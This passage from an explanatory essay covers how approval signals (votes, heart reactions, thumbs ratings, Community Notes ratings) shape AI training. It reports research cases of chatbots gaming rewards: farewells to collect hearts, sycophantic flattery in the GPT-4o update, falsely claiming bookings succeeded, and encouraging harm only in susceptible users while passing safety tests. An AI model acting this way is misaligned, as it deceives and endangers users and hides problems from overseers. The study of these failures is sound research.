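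Such votes do not appear to have led to bad choices. Administrators elected with many of them were as active afterwards as others and no more likely to lose the position for misconduct. Someone who writes "per above" may have checked the evidence and found nothing to add. A designer mainly has to decide how to count these votes, as with the participants in Li and colleagues' experiment who matched other people's punishments. Chen and colleagues scored the explanations with word lists and have not yet checked the scores against human readers' judgments.

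Designers can try to remove these influences statistically. Liu, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms*, model the chance that a vote on a Stack Exchange answer is positive as

P(upvote) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*q* + λ*R* + ν*L* + β/(1 + *D*))),

where *q* is the quality of the answer, *R* is the share of earlier votes that were positive, *L* is the answer's relative length and *D* is its position on the page. The numbers λ, ν and β measure how much each influence matters. Having estimated them from the order in which votes arrived, the researchers could calculate how people would have voted if every answer had appeared in the same place with the same earlier votes.

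In a hypothetical example where *q* and the last two terms are zero and λ is 2, an answer whose earlier votes were 90% positive would have an 86% chance of another upvote, and an identical answer whose earlier votes were evenly split would have a 73% chance. The adjustment would give both answers the same quality. On real data, the adjusted rankings agreed with GPT-4o's assessments of quality and with the sentiment of users' comments better than the site's own rankings did. Herding varied in strength across the study's 120 communities and was strong in mathematical ones.

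The adjustment assumes that nothing hidden affects both the votes and an answer's position. Even if that is true, *q* measures only what voters would approve of if they were not following each other. If most readers of the home-repair forum independently liked the advice to leave the power on, its adjusted score would still be high.

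## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

A chatbot's user has no earlier votes to copy and no audience to impress when reacting to a message, so herding and false enforcement, which distort community votes, are less of a problem. But users react as customers, mostly to whether a reply pleased them, and they often can't see its effects on other people or on themselves a month later.

These reactions therefore depend more on the user's own interest than on whether a response is harmful or deviant. For most questions this does no damage, because people tend to like correct and useful answers. But users can also dislike a response that prevents harm or like one that causes it. For example, a refusal to help track a former partner disappoints the user, even though it protects somebody else. Users may also be pleased by praise for a plan to stop taking medication, which can seriously harm them.

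### Meta's heart reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on the heart emojis that users can attach to its messages. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted a new user's return better than thumbs-ups did. When the share of messages with hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups.

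They then trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict whether a reply would get a heart. The training data was a million examples of up to ten conversation turns each. Replies with hearts made up 10% of the examples, about a hundred times their natural share. All other replies were labeled zero, whether the user hated them or liked them without giving a heart. P[Love] was therefore trained to count silence as a failure to please, unlike Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier, which counted it as approval.

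P[Love] predicted hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when real users tried each version. But it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the replies it scored highest were often emotional messages or farewells.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot with different weights on P[Love]. All three also had rewards for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of the versions in an A/B test. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

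| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can send many. According to the paper's introduction, the gain of up to 28% came while "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous because the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

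The chatbot's tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the highest weight began to close conversations for no reason, with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" In one conversation, it repeatedly said goodbye to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version without them.

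People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. P[Love] learned that farewells attract hearts, but apparently not that the conversation has to be over first. This resembles the agent that ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Han and colleagues suggest counting the P[Love] score only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness, but they leave this to future work.

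### A penalty for refusing correctly

P[Love] also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal even when refusing is right. Penalising correct conduct in this way resembles antisocial punishment, although the motives differ. A player who fines a generous member has benefited from that member's contribution, whereas a user who asks for something dangerous gets nothing from a refusal, and the people the refusal protects are not there to react.

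Han and colleagues tried to remove examples of this kind from the training data with a small safety classifier, but the bias hardly changed. They don't establish why. One plausible reason is that a reward model can score refusals poorly even if its training data contains none. If it has learned to predict hearts for warm and encouraging messages, it will give refusals low scores because they are neither. Deleting the examples removes some of the evidence against refusals, but the model still has no evidence in their favour to raise those scores.

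The researchers therefore left the data largely unfiltered and relied on the separate safety reward model, which was trained on experts' judgements. However, that model scored only replies to prompts written to provoke unsafe answers, while P[Love] scored replies to prompts from ordinary use. If an ordinary prompt called for a refusal, the safety model would not have scored the reply.

The safety results partly fit this explanation. With a weight of 0.1 on P[Love], unsafe replies rose by 1.4 percentage points and refusals of acceptable requests fell by 1.1, as expected if the chatbot had become less willing to refuse anything. With a weight of 0.3, unsafe replies stayed at about the same level, but refusals of acceptable requests rose almost back to where they had started, which a general reluctance to refuse would not explain.

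### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public problem with user reactions in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear enough that OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

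The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users' ratings can favour agreeable replies. The update also included better use of memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

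Testing each change separately could miss such a problem. In a hypothetical example, the main signal favours a frank reply over a flattering one by 6 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance towards flattery by 2.5 points. The frank reply is still ahead by 3.5 points with any one change and by 1 point with any two. With all three, the flattering reply leads by 1.5 points, and training starts to favour it.

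The episode is good evidence that user ratings can make sycophancy worse, but it is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, but it also said the company already used thumbs ratings to shape its models. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, saying the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI's explanation was also an early assessment of several changes made at once.

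OpenAI's tests before the launch had mostly looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. Such tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so they favoured much the same qualities as the new reward signal. Meta's A/B test had a similar limitation because it counted hearts. When a model is trained to attract a reaction, a rise in that reaction can't show whether the reaction was a good target.

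Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, but did not promise to stop training on users' ratings. Measuring long-term satisfaction could help detect flattery that users come to regret, but not advice that hurts somebody else while leaving the user content.

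### Sycophancy in newer models

Advice about personal conflicts often affects somebody else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility. Participants also became less likely to apologise and more convinced that they were right, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Yet they preferred the sycophantic models, even when the advice was bad. If their preferences were the reward signal, training would favour the advice that made them less likely to apologise.

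The 49% figure may be in percentage points. The Decoder reports that people affirmed users 39% of the time and that the models' rates were 38 to 55 points higher, so even the least sycophantic model affirmed users almost twice as often as people did. The Jerusalem Post reports that the models sided with the user in 51% of the moral dilemmas where people had disagreed with the user.

These models are not the newest, since a preprint, Cheng (2025), had already reported a similar result for 11 models in October 2025. Developers have since reported progress. On a test listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 14.5 and two versions of GPT-5 scored 5.2 and 4. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, though overly discouraging, dismissive or moralising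 replies had become slightly more common. A reward that only penalised agreement could push a model too far towards such replies.

It is also unclear how much of the sycophancy comes from training on approval. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The models first learned to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to favour preferred replies over rejected ones. Two also went through a final stage that rewarded answers that passed automatic checks. The table gives averages across the three models, calculated from the paper's results.

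| Test of sycophancy | After text prediction | After imitation | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the increase in flattering advice came earlier, when the models were imitating answers that developers had selected. Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences are probably not the main cause of sycophancy and that developers should also check earlier training data for it.

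This doesn't rule out the thumbs ratings as a cause of the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because the open models learned from prepared pairs of replies rather than from the reactions of a product's users, who may reward different things. But it suggests that user ratings often act on a tendency the model already has. OpenAI likewise said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

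*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the stage of training at which sycophancy arises depends on the kind of sycophancy. Models that had only learned to predict text were already influenced by a claim placed before the question, and more by a professor's claim than by an unreliable person's. But they largely kept their answers when a user simply objected afterwards. Every model with further training gave in to such objections more often than the model it was built from.

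That seems to conflict with the first row of the table, where dropping correct answers becomes less common with training, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues used increasingly elaborate objections, some with justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues' simplest objection gave no reason and no alternative answer.

Yao and colleagues also point out that counting changed answers mixes two things, how strongly a claim influences a model and how sure the model was beforehand. They measure the model's initial lead as

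gap = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer).

The claim's influence is the amount by which it reduces the gap between the log probabilities of the model's own answer and the suggested one. The model switches to the suggested answer only if this influence is at least as large as the gap. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.8 and the suggested one 0.1, a gap of 2.1, while another gives them 0.5 and 0.2, a gap of 0.9. A claim that reduces both gaps by 1.6 changes only the second model's answer. Training that makes a model more confident can therefore make it look less sycophantic, even if claims influence it just as much as before.

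A model is sometimes right to change its answer after a user objects. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when models had too little space to finish their reasoning, suppressing sycophancy also made them correct fewer mistakes. With enough space, the two were no longer linked, and objections led models to correct wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones. A test that allows only short replies can therefore exaggerate the damage that objections do.

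### Treating susceptible users differently

Average scores can miss a model that behaves badly with only a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using other language models to simulate users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on whether these simulated users would give its replies a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.

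In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. As with Meta's refusals, the feedback penalised correct conduct, in this case honesty.

In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist about wanting to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them. Williams and colleagues then made most users reward good advice and a small minority reward encouragement. Background notes described that minority as gullible or overly dependent on the therapist. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. It could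 also identify these users when the notes did not call them gullible.

This is the best strategy for a learner that maximises approval. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98% of users give a thumbs-up to good advice 70% of the time and to encouragement 10% of the time. The other 2% give a thumbs-up to good advice 20% of the time and to encouragement 90% of the time.

| Chatbot's behaviour | Overall share of thumbs-up |
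|---|---|
| Good advice for everyone | 69.0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for the susceptible 2% | 70.4% |

A chatbot that couldn't tell its users apart would learn to give everyone good advice, because the majority outweighs the minority. If it can tell them apart, it earns the most reward by harming the minority, and a developer who looked only at the total reward would see a small improvement. Williams and colleagues note that this is less of a danger with paid raters, because a model usually has no information about them.

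Standard tests did not reveal the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same on tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the scores, so a developer could easily have thought the problem was fixed. But the added data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total.

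The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and instead steered users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. Meta's filter had failed to remove a bias against good refusals. This filter removed an obvious kind of bad reply, but training still rewarded the chatbot for keeping users happy, so it learned another way to do that.

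Williams and colleagues did not intend the simulated feedback to represent typical users, and they call one of their four scenarios unrealistic. They argue that the results still matter if a small minority of real users reward harmful replies. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this training.

Within eight months, OpenAI had withdrawn its GPT-4o update and Meta had published its results. Both cases showed that training on real users' reactions can have unwanted effects, but not whether a model had learned to target susceptible people. Meta broke its results down by type of conversation, not by type of user, and OpenAI's A/B tests relied on aggregate figures. Williams and colleagues checked more directly by giving a model the same request from two users who differed only in their described character and comparing the advice.

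## Limiting whom a group may punish

Meta's researchers and Williams and colleagues tried to clean their training data by removing bad conversations, with limited success. Another option is to decide which sanctions count based on whom they target. Some groups in laboratory experiments have chosen to restrict their own sanctions in this way.

### Groups that vote on punishment

In *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2005) had 160 students at Brown University play a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. Each player had 10 experimental dollars a round, and every dollar put in the pot paid each member 40 cents. Taking a dollar from someone cost the punisher 25 cents. Players cast separate votes on whether members could punish someone who gave less than the group's average, exactly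 the average, or more. A proposal passed only if it got more yes votes than no votes.

Half the groups played three rounds without punishment and three with unrestricted punishment, then voted before rounds 7, 15 and 23. In their unrestricted rounds, 28% of punishments fell on above-average contributors. The other half voted before the first round and then every six rounds, so they never experienced unrestricted punishment.

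| Whom the group allowed its members to punish | Group votes |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 |
| Below-average contributors only | 98 |
| Below-average and average contributors | 4 |
| Average contributors only | 2 |
| Above-average contributors, under any rule | 0 |

In the first vote, the most common choice was to ban punishment altogether. By the last vote, nearly every group allowed members to punish only low contributors. Before each later vote, players saw what each of the four groups in their session had contributed and earned under its rules, so they could learn from other groups.

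Of the 17 groups that went from unrestricted punishment to punishing only low contributors, 14 contributed more in the first three rounds under the new rule, two contributed less and one stayed the same. Groups also earned more under the restricted rule than with unrestricted punishment or none. The published version, *Who to punish?* (2009), ranks their cooperation and efficiency among the highest in the literature. Some of the improvement may come from practice, since groups always played the unrestricted rounds first and played only three of them. But groups that switched from no punishment to the restricted rule also improved, and practice alone probably doesn't explain that, because contributions usually fall over time when nobody can punish.

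Ertan and colleagues estimate that under unrestricted punishment, an above-average contributor who gave a dollar less gained 98 cents, with 60 cents coming from keeping the dollar and 38 cents from avoiding punishment. The restricted rule removed the 38-cent gain. It also prevented free riders from striking back at high contributors who had punished them.

No group allowed members to punish high contributors, although 111 of the 640 individual votes on that question (17%) were in favour. If each member of a group of four independently votes yes with a probability of 17%, and nobody abstains, at least three will vote yes in about 1.8% of group votes. That is about three of the 160, so having none is a little lucky. With a probability of 35%, the share of mixed punishers that Bruhin and colleagues estimated across the sixteen cities, at least three would vote yes 13% of the time. With 55%,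 the share of players in Athens who punished in both directions, this rises to 39%.

People who punish generous members don't necessarily vote to allow it, so these figures are guesses about a different population. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment in a place where antisocial punishment is common. The best evidence for the safeguard therefore comes from students at one American university, where most players did not want to punish high contributors anyway.

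Voting on a general rule also differs from voting on each sanction. According to *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, players contributed more when individuals could punish on their own than when a majority had to agree on each punishment, and least when the decision had to be unanimous. Groups often failed to agree. A designer who counted a sanction only when several members backed it would block some sanctions that came from one member's grudge, but could also lose many justified ones.

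### Punishing the punishers

A group could instead let everyone punish and let members punish those who misuse that freedom. But free riders may use the same freedom for revenge. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) reports how much this cost players in the retaliation experiment described earlier.

In six stable groups, contributions averaged 3.5 tokens without punishment and 8.4 when players could punish and retaliate. Three comparison groups that could punish without facing retaliation averaged 14.8. Players in the stable groups retaliated against 30% of punishments, and about four in ten of those retaliations were harsher than the original punishment. After being punished, only 30% of players raised their next contribution, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's stable groups. In six of the ten rounds, the stable groups earned less than they had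 without punishment.

Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, blames the breakdown of cooperation on cooperators' reluctance to punish. That reluctance also affects training data, because a record from such a group contains few sanctions against free riding. A model that counted silence as approval, as Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier did, would learn that the group had no objection to free riding.

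Retaliation does not always lower cooperation. Andrighetto and colleagues gave players fixed identifiers so they could follow one another's behaviour from round to round, and did not find lower cooperation than in earlier experiments without retaliation. Contributions and earnings were higher whenever players could communicate, which fits Alsobay and colleagues' finding about chat.

Kamei, Sharma and Walker (2025), in *Collective Sanction Enforcement*, note that in earlier experiments, a second round of punishment harmed cooperation when only those punished in the first round could use it, and helped when anyone could punish anyone. Their own experiment ruled out revenge by injured players. Two players each chose whether to cooperate, and three observers with nothing at stake could then fine them. In one version, the observers could also fine each other afterwards, before the game ended.

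The 516 participants were students in Newcastle, Britain, and Sonipat, India. When another observer had fined a cooperator more than they had, observers fined that person in 45% to 48% of cases in Britain and 26% to 30% in India. They also fined observers who had been more lenient than they had towards someone who exploited a cooperator, in 55% of cases in Britain and 61% in India. Most of these cases were hypothetical, because each observer judged about 30 possible outcomes, of which only one or two were real.

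The table shows what a player would earn, after average fines, by cooperating with a cooperator or by exploiting one.

| | Cooperating | Exploiting |
|---|---|---|
| Without fines | 72.0 | 88.0 |
| Britain, observers fine only the players | 68.0 | 66.0 |
| Britain, observers can also fine each other | 64.4 | 58.0 |
| India, observers fine only the players | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| India, observers can also fine each other | 63.9 | 71.5 |

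Once observers could fine each other, cooperation became the better choice in Britain, by 6.4 points, but exploitation remained the better choice in India. The first column suggests that fines between observers did not protect cooperators in either country. Cooperators lost more to fines when observers could fine each other, 7.6 points instead of 4.0 in Britain and 8.1 instead of 5.1 in India. Cooperation became the better choice in Britain because fines on exploiters grew even more. With about 20 groups in each version, chance could account for some of these differences, and a longer game might have given observers time to learn restraint.

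A designer could copy this arrangement by asking members to rate each other's sanctions. This evidence suggests the ratings would help most in groups that already object to the misuse of sanctions.

### Choosing a group and agreeing on a norm

Fehr and Williams (2018), in *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, had players choose among four kinds of group at the start of each of 20 rounds. The first had no punishment. The second had ordinary peer punishment, in which any member could punish any other. In the third, members could also punish each other, but everyone first stated privately how much each participant should contribute, and the group saw the average answer. In the fourth, members answered the same question and could elect a judge. Only the judge could punish, and everyone shared the cost.

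Almost nobody chose ordinary punishment, the arrangement in most of the experiments described so far. After a few rounds, about 45% of players were in groups that combined the question with peer punishment, and about 55% in groups with a judge. Both kinds of group had very high contributions and needed little punishment. Antisocial punishment almost disappeared in the groups with a judge, but some remained in the groups where members punished each other. When the researchers removed the question, the share choosing peer punishment over a judge fell to about 30%.

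Earlier research found that the question alone does not affect cooperation, so it seems to work by helping people decide what to punish. A designer could ask raters to state a standard before they see any cases. In Abbink and colleagues' destructive game, however, the same question might only have helped players agree on how much money to waste.

Letting players choose their group also changes who punishes. Cooperative players entered the successful groups first, set high standards and elected judges like themselves. Groups with a judge also reached high cooperation when players could not choose their group, but took considerably longer. Sanctions from a group people chose to join may therefore target the right people partly because of who joined, and a model trained on those sanctions would learn nothing from the people who stayed away.

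A rule can also limit punishment without a vote or an election. Ohdaira (2026), in *Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference*, simulated populations of cooperators, defectors and loners, who take no part in the game. Each agent punished another with a probability proportional to the gap between its own payoff and the other's average payoff. Antisocial punishment was possible but brought no evolutionary advantage, and cooperators always did best.

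The agents in this simulation follow the formula because Ohdaira programmed them to. The formula also relies on free riders ending up richer than the cooperators in their own group, as they do in simple public goods games. Outside such games, people can be rich without having taken anything from anyone, and a penalty based on payoffs would punish them too.

### The rule as a training filter

A developer can apply the Brown students' rule to sanctions that people have already imposed. For each sanction, the program checks what the target contributed. If it was more than the group's average, the program discards the sanction or gives it less weight. The reward for an act becomes

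*R* = −*w* × *D*,

where *D* is the number of deduction points the act received. The weight *w* is 1 if the target gave the average or less, and a smaller number, down to 0, if the target gave more.

Fu and Putterman's *Appendix to When is Punishment Harmful to Cooperation?* distinguishes "perverse" from antisocial punishment, and Ertan and colleagues use "perverse" for punishment of above-average contributors. In the earlier group whose members gave 2, 6, 15 and 17 tokens, the filter would keep the lowest contributor's antisocial fine on the player who gave 6, because that player gave less than the group's average of 10.

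The table shows the penalty a model would face for each contribution in a group where everyone else gives 10 tokens. The punishers are the same two as before, one angry about harm and the other averse to deviance.

| Treatment of sanctions on above-average contributors | Model gives 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Half weight | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
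| Discarded | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At full weight, as before, the model does best by giving 10. At half weight it does best by giving 15, and with the sanctions discarded, giving 20 is no better than giving 15. If both punishers disliked deviance, the penalties at half weight would be 4, 2, 0, 1 and 2, and the model would again do best by giving 10. Discarding the sanctions would then make 10, 15 and 20 equally good, because the filter removes the penalty for generosity without adding a reward for it.

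A model whose reward also includes its tokens would learn to exploit the cut-off. Suppose each punishment point takes three tokens from it, as in the sixteen-city game. By giving 11 instead of 10, it would lose 0.6 tokens but avoid a three-token fine. Giving more than 11 would only reduce its earnings further. If every member learned this way, each would try to give slightly more than the others, and contributions might rise. A single model among people who give little would learn to give only slightly more than they do.

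After the vote, Brown's high contributors knew that nobody could punish them, so they had no reason to hold back. The filter is also applied later, to old records, so it cannot restore contributions that people withheld for fear of punishment.

### Measuring contribution without using the sanctions

These limits require a measure of contribution that does not come from the sanctions. In the laboratory, the computer records how many tokens each player gave before anyone punishes, but a forum has no such record. Its reputation scores are often totals of earlier votes, so a member downvoted for harmless eccentricity would look like a low contributor, and the filter would keep the downvotes.

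Even an independent measure has to be very accurate. In the first group in the thousand-act example, the average reward was −0.80 for a harmless eccentricity and −0.05 for a harmful habit everybody shared. If a filter discards sanctions on acts that a separate measure marks as harmless, and the measure is perfect, the eccentricity's reward rises to 0 and the habit's stays at −0.05. A model would then choose correctly, though by a small margin. If the measure is wrong about a share *e* of both kinds of act, the rewards become −0.80 × *e* and −0.05 × (1 − *e*), and the habit again earns the higher reward once *e* exceeds 5.9%. The margin is narrow because the group hardly ever punished the habit, and a filter cannot add the missing sanctions.

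The measure must also reflect how much a player benefits others, which is not always what a group counts as contributing. In the destructive game, a filter that counted tokens would protect the players who made the group poorer and keep the fines on those who refused to waste money. A filter that measured each player's effect on the group's total earnings would do the reverse.

A limit on whom a group may punish has to apply to the act, not the person's record. Someone who has written a hundred useful answers can still harass a newcomer, and a filter based on past contributions would discard complaints about it.

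Speech and advice have no obvious equivalent of the token count. Their length and frequency are easy to measure but reveal little about their value. On the home-repair forum, a developer could find out whether a repair worked, but most people who follow advice never report back, and anyone killed by an electric shock cannot. The benefit of a refusal is even harder to measure, because the benefit is that somebody outside the conversation was not harmed.

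## Counting only agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging scores an item by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree, rather than by its total approval. Unlike a filter based on contributions, it needs only the sanctions and a record of who imposed them.

The best-studied example is Community Notes, the system that X uses to add corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers propose short notes with sources and rate each other's notes. X displays a note under a post only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

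### How Community Notes scores a note

Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). As Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, the core of the algorithm predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

*r*ᵤₙ = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ,

where μ is the general level of ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's own quality term. The last two numbers are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up, and if they have opposite signs, it goes down.

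The program estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, so nobody has to label raters as left or right. Li and Bakker (2026) write in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the rater's viewpoint closely follows political ideology in practice. The program uses viewpoints to explain as much of the ratings as it can, and the approval that remains is the note's score, *i*ₙ. X's published ranking guide has put the usual cut-off for display at 0.40.

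In an invented example, 80 raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 have a viewpoint of +1. All are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2.

| | Helpful ratings from the 80 | Helpful ratings from the 20 | Total | Note's viewpoint | Quality term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 (95%) | 1 (5%) | 77 | −0.45 | 0.30 |
| Note B | 56 (70%) | 14 (70%) | 70 | 0 | 0.50 |

Note A has more approval in total, but X would display only note B. For note A, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.45 = 0.95 for the larger side and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.45 = 0.05 for the smaller one, which matches the ratings exactly. The quality term is the average of the two sides' approval rates, minus μ, so the 80 raters on the larger side together count for no more than the 20 on the smaller side.

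The real program also pulls every quality term towards zero, and Li and Bakker point out that this lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. A simplified version of the adjustment is

*i*ₙ = *m* × *d* / (*m* + *k*),

where *m* is the number of ratings, *d* is the quality term without the adjustment and *k* sets the strength of the pull. If *k* is 5, note B would score 0.33 with ten ratings and 0.45 with fifty, so X would display it only in the second case. A low score can mean that people disliked a note or that few of them saw it.

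### Training a model on agreement

Li, De and colleagues, who include three members of X's Community Notes team, proposed in June 2025 that language models write notes and learn from the ratings. They call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how various types of user would rate a draft. The system would combine these predictions into an expected quality term and use it as the reward signal for the note-writing model. People would still rate every note and decide which ones X displays.

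A writer trained on total approval would learn to produce notes like A, while one trained on the quality term would learn to produce notes like B. This difference depends on the bridging step, which not every method called reinforcement learning from community feedback includes. Tong and colleagues use the same name for their method, but they trained on citation counts, which do not show whether rival camps agree.

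Li, De and colleagues name four risks. The first is "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong. More capable models could also assemble convincing evidence for false claims, which would make errors harder for raters to spot. The second is that all notes converge on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. The third is that volunteers lose interest in writing notes if AI writes most of them, and the fourth is that they receive more notes than they can rate.

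The researchers suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or line of research, to counter blandness. One AI could also argue against a note while another defends it, and the rater would judge between them, which might help raters catch errors. Both ideas were suggestions for research and had not been tested.

### AI writers since September 2025

X admitted the first AI writer in September 2025. Anyone can apply to run one, but the largest, the Community Writer, comes from X's own team. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. One of its two writing models is CN Grok, a version of the Grok language model that the team trained further on what people had previously found helpful. This training is close to the 2025 proposal, but Miller and colleagues do not name the method, so the reward may not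 be a predicted quality term.

Another customised Grok model predicts whether raters will approve of each draft, and the system drops drafts that seem likely to fail. After a note is published, a separate model checks its ratings every minute, grouped by the raters' viewpoints, and deletes the note if it is unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings.

In four weeks of June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X displayed, though its notes received only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no proposed note from a human and 30% had none from an AI. These figures show that the Community Writer is good at winning approval from both sides, but Miller and colleagues did not test whether its notes are accurate. High success rates have the same weakness here as Meta's count of hearts, because the Community Writer's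 designers built it to achieve them.

X also limits how much each AI writer can publish, based on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / (helpful + not helpful + undecided).

Suppose a writer has 100 recent notes, of which 22 are helpful, 2 are not helpful and 76 are undecided. Its hit rate is 20%, which lets it publish 500 notes a day. It then writes 100 accurate notes about partisan disputes, and each collects at least ten ratings but no agreement. Its hit rate falls to 10%, and its daily limit drops to 50. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid such disputes even if they can get the facts right.

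The Community Writer already selects posts where a note is likely to succeed. X's largest feed of candidate posts included 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a successful note. After the selection, 55.8% remained. Some of this selection is unrelated to controversy, because a note needs about ten ratings to be displayed and posts with few views rarely attract that many.

### Outside tests of AI-written notes

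Li and Bakker compared AI and human notes on the same posts. They built an AI writer from general-purpose commercial models, and it published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, centrist and left-leaning raters scored its notes about 10 points higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 1 point higher.

But X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes tended to arrive later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

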